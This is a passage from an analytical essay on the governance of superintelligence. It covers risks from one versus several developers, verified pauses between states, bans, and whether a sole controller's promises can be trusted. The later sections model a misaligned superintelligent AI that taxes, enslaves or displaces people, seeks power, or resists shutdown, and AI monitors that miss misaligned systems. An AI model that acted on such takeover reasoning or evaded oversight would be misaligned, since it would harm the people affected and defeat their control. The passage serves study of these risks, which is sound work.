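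That guess also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept much more concentration of power to slow the race.

Some people support a merger because they expect rising training costs to force one anyway. Forethought doubts this. If AGI costs 100 billion dollars to develop and earns 250 billion, two projects can each take half of the revenue and still make a profit. High costs could therefore reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one.

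### Why fewer projects might be safer

Another argument for fewer projects applies even if developers are not racing. Each project that builds a very powerful system risks losing control of it. Suppose that this risk is 5 percent per project, that failures are independent, and that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 5 percent with one project, 14 percent with three and 23 percent with five.

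Disagreement between developers adds to the danger. Suppose a system is too dangerous to launch, but each developer has a one-in-five chance of wrongly judging it safe. A sole developer would have a 20 percent chance of launching it. With five developers judging independently, the chance that at least one launches it is 67 percent. Researchers call this problem, in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone, the "unilateralist's curse."

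Rendall and colleagues apply this idea to superintelligence. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This weakens the argument as a case for a national project, because merging the leading American companies would remove a few chances of disaster but would do nothing about careless developers elsewhere.

Both calculations also assume that developers fail independently. If developers train their systems in similar ways and share mistaken beliefs, they will tend to fail together, and each extra project will add less risk than calculated.

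### Why one project's mistakes are harder to catch

A sole project has no outside developer that could notice its mistakes or build a system able to contain a dangerous AI system. How much this matters depends on whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each project has a 20 percent chance of failing. If a single failure is fatal, the risk is 20 percent with one project and 49 percent with three. If well-behaved systems can contain a bad one, so that a catastrophe happens only when every project fails, the risk is still 20 percent with one project but only 0.8 percent with three.

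The choice between one project and several depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. People who favour fewer projects point out that humans are fragile and that an engineered disease would have to succeed only once, so a well-behaved system built a few months before the attacker's might not help much. People who favour several projects expect defenders to have AI that is nearly as capable as the attacker's, and more of it.

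With several projects, there are also several attempts to make AI safe, and one success could help everybody. If one company proved that a common training method produces deceptive systems, every other developer would have a reason to change it. Governments sometimes share safety knowledge even with enemies. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Companies may be less willing to share a method that gives them a commercial advantage.

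Extra projects are probably most useful early, when people can survive a failure and learn from it, and most dangerous later, when they might not recover from one. This would favour allowing several developers now and restricting the most dangerous work as AI becomes more capable.

### One regulator over several developers

A regulator could impose such restrictions without becoming the only developer. Forethought suggests that developers might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. This would limit the number of dangerous attempts without merging the companies. To stop the leading developer from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the developer sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model.

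Some people would call a single regulator centralisation too, since it would decide who may train which AI systems, but it would not own a superintelligence itself. Its mistakes could still affect every company at once, and it would depend on the companies for much of what it knows.

The kind of limit the body chooses matters a great deal when a foreign rival is racing. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the leading country's own systems from 75 to 65 percent, and a rule that researchers may use only older models to develop new ones lowers it to 68 percent. But when the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global probability of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87 percent. Both limits slow the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up and two countries have extremely dangerous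 systems at the same time. The waiting period that Amodei wants before companies use new models in research is a form of the older-models rule, though its effect would depend on its length. Limits that spread the delay over the whole period do much better in the model.

### A verified agreement between states

Governments could deal with the foreign rival by agreeing to pause together. Gan models an agreement in which both countries stop capability research, continue safety research and monitor each other. If they keep to it for 24 months, the modeled probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 7 percent. This assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff period can end the danger from the other's systems. If it can't, the probability is 79 percent with the pause and 99 percent without it.

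Each country would be tempted to continue in secret. The follower progresses partly through its own research but mostly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to close a six-month gap. But both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and takes less time to catch up.

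Gan gives each outcome a value to work out whether monitoring could prevent this. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1 if the other finds out and restarts its own programme. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is not worthwhile when

2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which requires p to be at least 32 percent. This is a modest target, but inspectors have to meet it before the cheat catches up. As that time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

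| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Is the agreement still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example the agreement lasts until about month 19. If both countries also commit to equal safety research, and inspectors can verify this, it lasts until month 25 or 26. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to almost month 32, while doubling the price prevents it from starting. The agreement also cannot start at the original price if the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

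The dates deserve little confidence because Gan chose the values for illustration. With the takeoff model's own risks, the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, a race would be so deadly that a country would rather keep waiting even if another cheated, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The example also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, although the leader would still complete the takeoff period first after restarting.

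The safer conclusion is that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in the main example would last only until about month 11. Negotiators could therefore gain time by limiting the growth of compute as well as its use.

### A ban on superintelligence

Some people think nobody should build superintelligence, whether alone or in competition. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence in one system. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but lacks that combination. Governments would measure the compute developers use, cap it by law and through security features in the chips, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Aguirre thinks this is enforceable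 because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

If a ban held, nobody could race to superintelligence, and nobody would gain the power that makes a sole controller's promises so hard to enforce. Humanity would have to give up the benefits of superintelligence or wait longer for them, although Aguirre expects Tool AI to provide many of them.

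A ban might be hard to sustain. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Governments would then have to monitor a growing number of ordinary computers, and a world body with enough power to do this everywhere could itself come close to single-entity control.

Someone would also have to decide when a ban should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the environment, among others, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Without such conditions, governments might keep a ban after the danger had passed, because all of them would normally have to agree to end it.

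Finke recommends that an agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, which took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. In Finke's scenario the signatories cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

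### Whether many controllers would protect people better

Several controllers can check one another, but competition between them can also reduce everyone else's influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power, and even if each system did what its owner asked.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60 percent of economic output and consumer spending for about 70 percent, so businesses need people as both workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to carry out a cruel order. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, governments and businesses would have less reason to care what people want. Countries that live on oil revenue already have a milder version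 of this problem, because a government can more easily ignore citizens whose taxes it doesn't need.

Competition would speed up the change. A company that insisted on human approval for every important decision could lose business to one that let AI decide. Its managers might hand over the decisions even if they disliked where this was heading, because otherwise a rival would replace their company. Governments would face similar pressure in defence and administration. People could lose most of their influence this way even though nobody had wanted them to.

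A single controller would not face this pressure, so it could choose to keep people in charge. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to protect people from another may only move the problem from one to the other. If AI companies earned most of a country's income and the government taxed them to support everyone else, people would depend on the government much more than it depended on them. A sole controller with superintelligence would be the extreme case, because it might need nobody's labour, taxes or cooperation from the start.

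Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with history and economic reasoning, but nobody has yet observed the full process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost influence. The objection is reasonable, since people losing their jobs could still vote and demand limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to resist such limits, and think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

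Competition could also favour AI systems that care less about people. Suppose one group of AI-run businesses grows by 10 percent a year, and another grows by 9 percent because it spends some of its income on human welfare. If they start at the same size, the first group will be about two and a half times as large as the second after a century. Regulation could remove this advantage by requiring every business to spend the same amount, but only if the regulator remained stronger than the businesses.

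Rivalry makes it harder for one controller to dominate, because the others can ally against any that grows too strong, as states have often done. But such an alliance would protect its own members, and would protect everyone else only while some of those members still needed people's votes, taxes or work.

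## Whether the body in charge can make a believable promise

A controller that needed nobody's votes, taxes or work could still promise to share its power or wealth. It would have good reason to do so before it took control, because rivals might otherwise race against it or attack it. But those rivals would have to cooperate before they knew whether it would keep its promise.

### The promise as a game

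Economists often analyse this kind of situation as a game with two stages. First the future controller makes a promise, for example that every country will receive a share of the income from AI, and the others decide whether to cooperate. Then, once its control is secure, the controller decides whether to keep the promise. If it cares only about its own gains and losses, it keeps the promise when

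p × L ≥ G

Here G is what the controller would gain by breaking the promise, L is what it would lose if others punished it, and p is the chance that they would.

In an invented example, everything the controller has is worth 1. Breaking the promise would gain it 0.4, and punishment would take away 0.9. If the chance of punishment is 50 percent, the expected loss is 0.45, which is more than the gain, so the controller keeps the promise. At 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.045 and the controller breaks it. The others can foresee this, so they refuse to cooperate, even if the controller would gladly have bound itself to get their cooperation.

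A harsher penalty can't make up for such a low chance of punishment. At 5 percent, the penalty would have to be eight times everything they have, and nobody can lose that much. Even the threat of losing everything works only if the chance of punishment is at least 40 percent.

Others can punish a breach only if they discover it and are able to act. If they have a 50 percent chance of discovering it and a 10 percent chance of then being able to act, the chance of punishment is 5 percent. In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, a 32 percent chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating because the other country could restart its own programme. Under single-entity control no rival could do this, so better monitoring alone would achieve little. Judges, voters or staff could still punish the controller from inside, for as long as it depended on them.

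### Why good intentions are not enough

The controller in this game is selfish, but good intentions don't remove time inconsistency, as the flood-plain example showed. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households.

Kydland and Prescott give patents as another example. Society gains by promising inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, society would gain more by letting everybody copy it. A government that always did what was best at the time would cancel every patent, and people would have much less reason to invent anything. Kydland and Prescott therefore want policymakers to follow rules, though not because they think policymakers are "stupid or evil". They suggest that Congress could pass rules for taxes and monetary policy that take effect only after two years, so that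 nobody could change them to suit the moment.

A two-year delay binds a government only if the government can't repeal it on its own and someone else, such as a legislature or a court, can enforce it. Governments also have reason to keep honouring patents because they want more inventions. A controller whose AI did all the inventing would no longer have that reason, and if it also controlled the courts, it could cancel its promises to human inventors.

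### How the English Crown became a reliable borrower

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and forced the lenders to renew it. He then stopped paying interest too. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) explains how the Crown's promises became believable after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

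Under the new settlement, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament could also audit his spending. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. William could afford a major war against France because lenders had good reason to expect repayment.

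Parliament's supporters had by then removed two kings, so the threat of punishment was believable, which raised p in the game. Parliament also gave the Crown a reliable income, which lowered G, the Crown's gain from cheating its lenders.

Cox (2011) explains the change differently. He regards the broken loan agreements as a symptom, and argues that the central achievement was making royal advisers answer for the Crown's policies. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto can make a government's promises more believable, but that this depends on the society's partisan interests. Both points make the English solution harder to apply to AI. A controller whose AI systems carried out its orders would have few advisers to hold to account, and a veto gives little protection if the people who hold it would benefit from the broken promise.

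Military force is an even bigger difference. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. AI that could run weapons and police a population would give whoever controlled it the equivalent of a standing army, without soldiers who might change sides.

Concern for their reputation can lead rulers to keep some promises that no one can enforce. Medieval states mostly repaid their debts because they wanted to borrow again. But two kings seized their lenders' wealth once they had found another source of money. Edward I did this to England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did it to the Templars in similar circumstances.

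*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems that deal with people. In its model, an AI system pays a supplier the full value of their cooperation only if it can't get the same cooperation elsewhere. Being useful would therefore not protect people whose work somebody else, or another machine, could do for less.

### Why elites shared the vote

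The rich men who governed Britain extended the vote to much poorer people in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the new voters then taxed them. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote mainly to prevent a revolution. A promise of generous payments would have been cheaper, but the poor had no reason to believe it. They could threaten a revolution only at certain times, and the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote gave the poor the power to decide later taxes.

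The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the Nobel Prize in economics, uses a simple model to show that the lack of a believable promise hurts both sides. In an example with invented numbers, four-fifths of people are ordinary workers and the rest are the ruling elite. Everyone can earn 10 in the formal economy, where the elite can tax away all of it. Workers can instead earn 6 in the informal economy, where the elite can take only half.

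- If the elite can't bind itself, workers expect to lose all their formal earnings, so they work informally and keep 3 each. Each member of the elite gets 22, and average income is 6.8.
- If both sides could make a binding deal and split the gain equally, everyone would work in the formal economy. Workers would get 5 each, members of the elite 30, and average income would be 10.

Without a binding deal, workers can still revolt, but a revolt destroys part of the economy. They gain by revolting if more than 30 percent of the economy would survive, because each would then get more than 3. To avoid this, the elite gives up power peacefully by sharing the vote. If less than 30 percent would survive, the elite keeps its power. AI-run security forces could make a revolt hopeless or far more destructive, and the elite in this model would then have no reason to share anything.

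Acemoglu and Robinson also found that the elite is less likely to extend the vote when the threat of revolution is frequent, because the threat makes its promises believable without the vote. They think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state without extending the vote. Lasting leverage is therefore more useful than a brief opportunity. People who now have some leverage over AI developers, as workers, customers and voters, may be like the British poor, whose opportunity could pass.

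Voting rights tend to last because people form parties and trade unions that would lose out if those rights were removed, and because democracy gives ordinary people more control over the army. Even so, several Latin American countries swung between democracy and dictatorship in the twentieth century. If a controller no longer needed soldiers, voting rights would lose one of their main protections.

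### When one side is about to become much stronger

Authorities or crowds at home could punish kings and elites who broke their promises, but there is often nobody who can punish a country for doing so. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows that two states may then fight just because one of them is about to become much stronger, even if they know each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change.

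Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 over the long run, of which 1 comes in the first year. A war would cost each state 1. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 4 from a war. From next year, one of them would win 90 percent of the time. A permanent even split would give each 5, which both prefer to war. But next year the stronger state could demand everything, because the weaker one could no longer expect to gain by fighting. The rising state can therefore believably offer no more than this year's 1. The other state attacks now, because it expects 4 from war and at most 1 from peace.

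The weaker state in this example fears the terms it will have to accept later, not an invasion. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon doesn't claim that such fears usually cause wars by themselves. In 1914, for example, the growth of Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk war, but other causes mattered too.

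Superintelligence could shift power much further and faster than Russia's growth did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive advantage. No other country could then seriously punish it for breaking a treaty. If it could guarantee that it would share its wealth and leave other countries alone, they would much rather accept that than risk nuclear war. Without that guarantee, they might attack first.

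*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries in this position. It could try to convince them that it would not want to "trample" them, or it could ensure that it would gain nothing by doing so or would be unable to. Convincing them of its wishes might be easier, but would reassure them only as long as they expected those wishes to last. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit its own strength to avoid an attack. This would be a difficult step for a government that is about to win.

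### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The best time for rivals to agree to share may be while each could still lose. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. They expect each country to prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources to a 20 percent chance of everything.

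This preference makes sense if additional resources are worth less to a country the more it already has. Suppose their value grows with the square root of the amount, so that a fifth of the world's resources is worth about 0.45 to a country and all of them are worth 1. A guaranteed fifth is then worth more than twice as much as a one-in-five chance of everything, which is worth 0.2.

The argument is weaker if rivals are confident of winning. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that an actor who expects to win may prefer racing to sharing. In the square-root example, a country that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning would accept no less than 64 percent of the resources. If both countries were this confident, they would demand 128 percent between them and could not agree. If each thought its chance was 50 percent, either would accept as little as 25 percent. Uncertainty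 about who will win therefore makes agreement easier only if the rivals recognize that they are uncertain.

Even if rivals sign an agreement to share, the winner will have no incentive to honour it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. If each side thought the other had only a one-in-ten chance of complying, a promised share of 20 percent would mean an expected share of 2 percent. Uncertainty about who will win makes rivals more willing to promise, but something else has to make the winner comply.

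MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same problem within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on that power.

### The 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders argued about a promise of this kind when AGI was still far off. They had started the organisation partly to prevent anybody from controlling AGI alone. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. In 2016, Musk wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Altman's first plan, in 2015, would have distributed control less widely. A foundation would own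 the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear.

By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive. On September 20 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent him and Altman an email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces in full. They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them he did not want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They feared that as the company approached AGI he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary".

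That phrase describes time inconsistency. Sutskever and Brockman only had to believe that Musk might want something different later, even if he was sincere at the time. They also rejected his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. In terms of the game, their resignation would be a serious penalty in 2017 but would become trivial by the time it was most needed.

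Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He ended the discussions and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had firmly committed to staying. The next day Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

The email doesn't prove that Musk would have broken his word, because he was never in a position to do so. The people who wrote it were negotiating and had interests of their own. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. But they badly wanted to work with Musk and had offered to give up their equity and personal control to do so. They were still unwilling to rely on a personal assurance, and asked for a structure in which he could not become a dictator even if he chose to.

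### Three ways a promise can fail

In the game, the controller could keep its promise but deliberately breaks it because it gains more that way. Punishment can deter this if it is likely enough.

A promise can also fail because the controller's leaders or values change, even if the people who made it were honest. Their successors can weaken the safeguards without openly abolishing them. In the 1680s the English Crown issued new charters to many boroughs to keep its opponents out of Parliament. According to North and Weingast, those boroughs then elected 104 members, of whom only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the king. Parliament still existed, but it had almost lost the ability to restrain him.

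The third failure can happen even if the controller is honest and its leaders never change. The controller may order its AI to serve everybody but be unable to tell whether the AI obeys. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the "model spec", a document that sets out how an AI system should behave. A spec might require the system to obey both the American constitution and the president. It should then also cover what to do if the president's orders seem unconstitutional, and how sure the system must be before it refuses. A published spec is only another promise unless outsiders can verify that the system follows it. With verification, other countries could judge how threatening the system was, and treaties would be easier to make.

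Using AI to check other AI may not solve this. In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, inspectors come from the same population as the systems they inspect, so the chance of detecting a violation falls as misaligned systems become more common. For example, a 50 percent chance when every system is aligned falls to 30 percent when 40 percent of systems are misaligned.

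A measure that prevents one failure may do nothing about another, or make it worse. Threatening to punish a controller for breaking a promise doesn't help if its AI is secretly failing to carry the promise out. Elections make a deliberate breach riskier for a leader, but they bring in new leaders who never made the promise. If nobody can tell what the AI is doing, a dishonest controller can blame a deliberate breach on a technical fault.

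### How small risks add up

A promise to protect long-term human interests has to last for generations, so even a small yearly risk matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the promise lapses permanently, for any reason. The chance that it survives is then about 61 percent after 50 years (0.99^50) and 37 percent after 100 (0.99^100).

| Chance of lapse each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years |
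|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

Nobody knows how likely a promise made by a controller of advanced AI is to fail in a given year, and that risk may change over time. An institution that survives its first decades may become more secure as people come to rely on it. If the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years, the promise would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. AI could help lower the risk by carrying out the founders' instructions long after they had died, but this would also lock in any mistakes in those instructions.

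Recovery matters as much as the risk of a lapse. If a promise has a 1 percent chance of lapsing each year, and people have a 10 percent chance each year of restoring it after a lapse, it will be in force about 91 percent of the time in the long run. Countries that lose democracy sometimes regain it, often with outside help or after a defeat in war. If nobody could replace a sole controller, the chance of recovery might be close to zero, and the table would then apply.

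### Promises kept without an enforcer

The game covers only controllers that weigh the gain from breaking a promise against the penalty. Others might keep a promise because they think it right, so a controller could still be likely to keep its word. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a controller would keep its promise on principle, and a 30 percent chance that it would cheat whenever cheating pays. With a 5 percent chance of punishment, the promise in the first example is still 70 percent likely to hold. Raising the chance of punishment to 50 percent would make it certain to hold. The lack of an enforcer is a good reason to doubt the promise, but how much to doubt it depends on what the controller is like, which no one can learn from the game.

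North and Weingast accept that rulers sometimes honour commitments without being forced to, but they write that rulers have very seldom made their promises believable through good behaviour alone. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing social values and political competition probably also helped to extend the vote, especially to women. So the fear of revolution does not explain every case of powerful people sharing power.

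The kings' reasons for cheating may not apply to a sole controller. Kings usually broke their promises when expensive wars left them short of money, and a controller without rivals would have no such wars to pay for. AI companies have also weakened their promises while facing many competitors, and Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons. A sole controller would not face that pressure. If AI made the controller immensely rich, sharing would also cost it little, so G, like p, might be small.

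Even a small gain is enough to tempt a selfish controller to break a promise if the expected penalty is smaller. Every ruler in the historical record needed soldiers, taxpayers or lenders, including those who kept their promises freely. Their conduct is weak evidence of how a ruler who needed none of these people would behave, so confidence in a sole controller would have to come mainly from its own interests or character.

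## Whether self-interest or good character would protect people

A ruler who lives off taxes has a selfish reason to keep taxpayers alive and working. If a sole controller of AI had the same reason, people might be fairly safe even without an enforceable promise. The economist Mancur Olson worked out how far this kind of self-interest protects people.

### Why a bandit might settle down

Warlords ruled much of China in the 1920s. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asks why most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the bandits he fought. Feng taxed them heavily and continually, whereas a bandit robbed them and left.

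Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he can because he has no stake in what happens after he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take a regular share, and people have a reason to work because they keep the rest. Taking a regular share gives him an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in the prosperity of the people he takes from.

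Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if the ruler took nothing, and each percentage point of tax lowers output by 1 unit because people work and invest less.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish ruler stops raising taxes at 50 percent, because a higher rate would bring in less. People escape ruin but keep only a quarter of what they would have had untaxed. The ruler also neglects some useful public works. He gets half of any extra output, so he will pay for a canal only if it raises output by at least twice its cost. A canal that cost 10 and added 15 would make the country richer, but he wouldn't build it because he would get back only 7.5.

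Olson recalls a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government because the king owns the country and so repairs it, as an owner repairs a house. Olson agrees that an absolute ruler would make repairs, but compares such a ruler to someone who owns all the wealth in a country, including people's labour, and charges a monopoly price for everything.

Martin McGuire and Olson compare autocrats with democratic majorities in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). Members of a ruling majority also earn a living, so when output falls they lose earnings as well as tax revenue. They therefore take less than an autocrat would. In the example above, a ruling group that earned 30 percent of the country's income would set a tax of about 29 percent, and one that earned half or more would take nothing for itself. A controller that shared widely in people's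 earnings would therefore treat them better than one that only taxed them.

Allowing people to govern themselves locally would not have the same effect. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) models an autocrat who lets a democratic local government tax and spend as it likes. The autocrat's tax rate is already higher than a democracy would choose, so the local government does nothing, because any further tax would leave citizens worse off even if all the revenue were spent on them.

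### Patient and impatient rulers

An encompassing interest restrains only a ruler who cares about later years. Suppose people have produced 50, expecting the ruler to take half, and he considers seizing it all. They would then produce so little that he could take only 5 a year from them. In Thompson's model of a powerful AI, the ruler goes on taxing if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the ruler gets by seizing everything now (50), T is the yearly tax (25) and s is the yearly take after a seizure (5). The ruler's patience, δ, is the value it places on next year's income compared with this year's. In this example, the ruler taxes if δ is at least 0.56. If δ is 0.9, taxing forever is worth 250, compared with 95 for seizing everything. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 50, compared with 55 for seizing.

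A ruler who expects to lose power soon acts like an impatient ruler. Olson thinks this explains many of the confiscations, unpaid loans and debased coins in the history of monarchy. Subjects therefore also have a selfish reason to want their king to live long and have a clear heir. But a body strong enough to choose the next absolute ruler could also remove the present one, so the succession is often uncertain. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected property and contracts.

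This argument implies that a sole controller should be safer for people than an insecure one, since it has no rivals who might replace it. But this holds only if the controller wants what people produce. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximising business, which describes Stalin or Mao poorly. A ruler who would rather remake society than collect taxes may accept a large fall in output.

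### A superintelligence as the ruler

Thompson assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. He then makes people's position progressively weaker:

- If people can punish theft at a bearable cost, the AI buys the zinc.
- If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival's territory. A patient AI takes less so that they will stay.
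- If there is only one such AI, people cannot leave. A patient AI taxes them as a stationary bandit would.
- If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on. The AI must then pay in advance if it wants more.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This argues against assuming that a powerful, selfish AI must destroy humanity, but it doesn't support having only one AI, because people in the model do better when several AIs compete for them. That benefit depends on the AIs not colluding and on at least one rival taking less.

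The last case also depends on demanding conditions. People would have to act together to withhold their work, even though each could gain by trading privately. The AI would have to prefer leaving them alone to taking their land and what little else they had.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against giving AI only short-term goals, which some safety researchers have proposed to make it less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. If such a system became all-powerful anyway, it would have little reason to leave people anything. The warning does not count against the proposal if short-term goals would keep the system from seeking that much power.

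A powerful AI might also gain by limiting its own freedom. In the tax example, suppose people do not trust the AI to stop at 50 percent, so they work as if the rate were 70 percent. They produce 30, and a 50 percent tax brings in 15. If they trusted the limit, they would produce 50 and the AI would get 25. Thompson suggests the AI could commit to a fixed tax schedule, a maximum share or a fair procedure before it takes anything.

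The extra 10 a year gives the AI a reason to want a believable limit, but it doesn't make any limit believable. Olson points out that an absolute ruler can overrule every judge, so his promises are "never completely credible". A reputation for keeping to the limit would reassure people only while they thought the AI still wanted their work.

Even when the argument succeeds, it establishes very little protection for people. Thompson applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people, and expects such an owner, if patient, to provide food, healthcare and education only to the extent that they raise output. People would survive, and the AI would have no reason for pointless cruelty. But people would have no say in their future, and the AI would spend nothing on anyone whose work did not repay the cost.

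### When human work is worth little

All of this depends on people producing something the controller wants. Thompson argues that they would, even if AI were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. An AI that could design tiny machines or solve problems of interstellar travel would give up a lot by mining zinc itself, so it would do better to leave the mining to people.

This gives the AI a reason to use people's labour if they are there anyway, but people also take up land, energy and materials. Suppose they still produce up to 100 a year, and the controller now earns 1,000 from its own machines. The best tax rate is still 50 percent and brings in 25, but this is only 2.4 percent of the controller's income.

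If machines could earn 40 a year from the resources that people use, the controller would gain 15 a year by taking those resources away. In this case, a more patient controller would have a stronger reason to take them, because it would place more value on future gains.

People would be only a little safer if the machines could earn 20, because removing people would then cost the controller 5 a year, or about half a percent of its income. If the controller saw a 1 percent chance each year of a revolt that would cost it that year's income, its expected loss from keeping people would be about 10 a year, so removing them would again be more profitable.

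Horses show what can happen to a useful partner that is no longer needed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Unlike horses, people can see the change coming and act while others still need them.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. Such an AI would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would offer more if the harm were greater. But it is unclear what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

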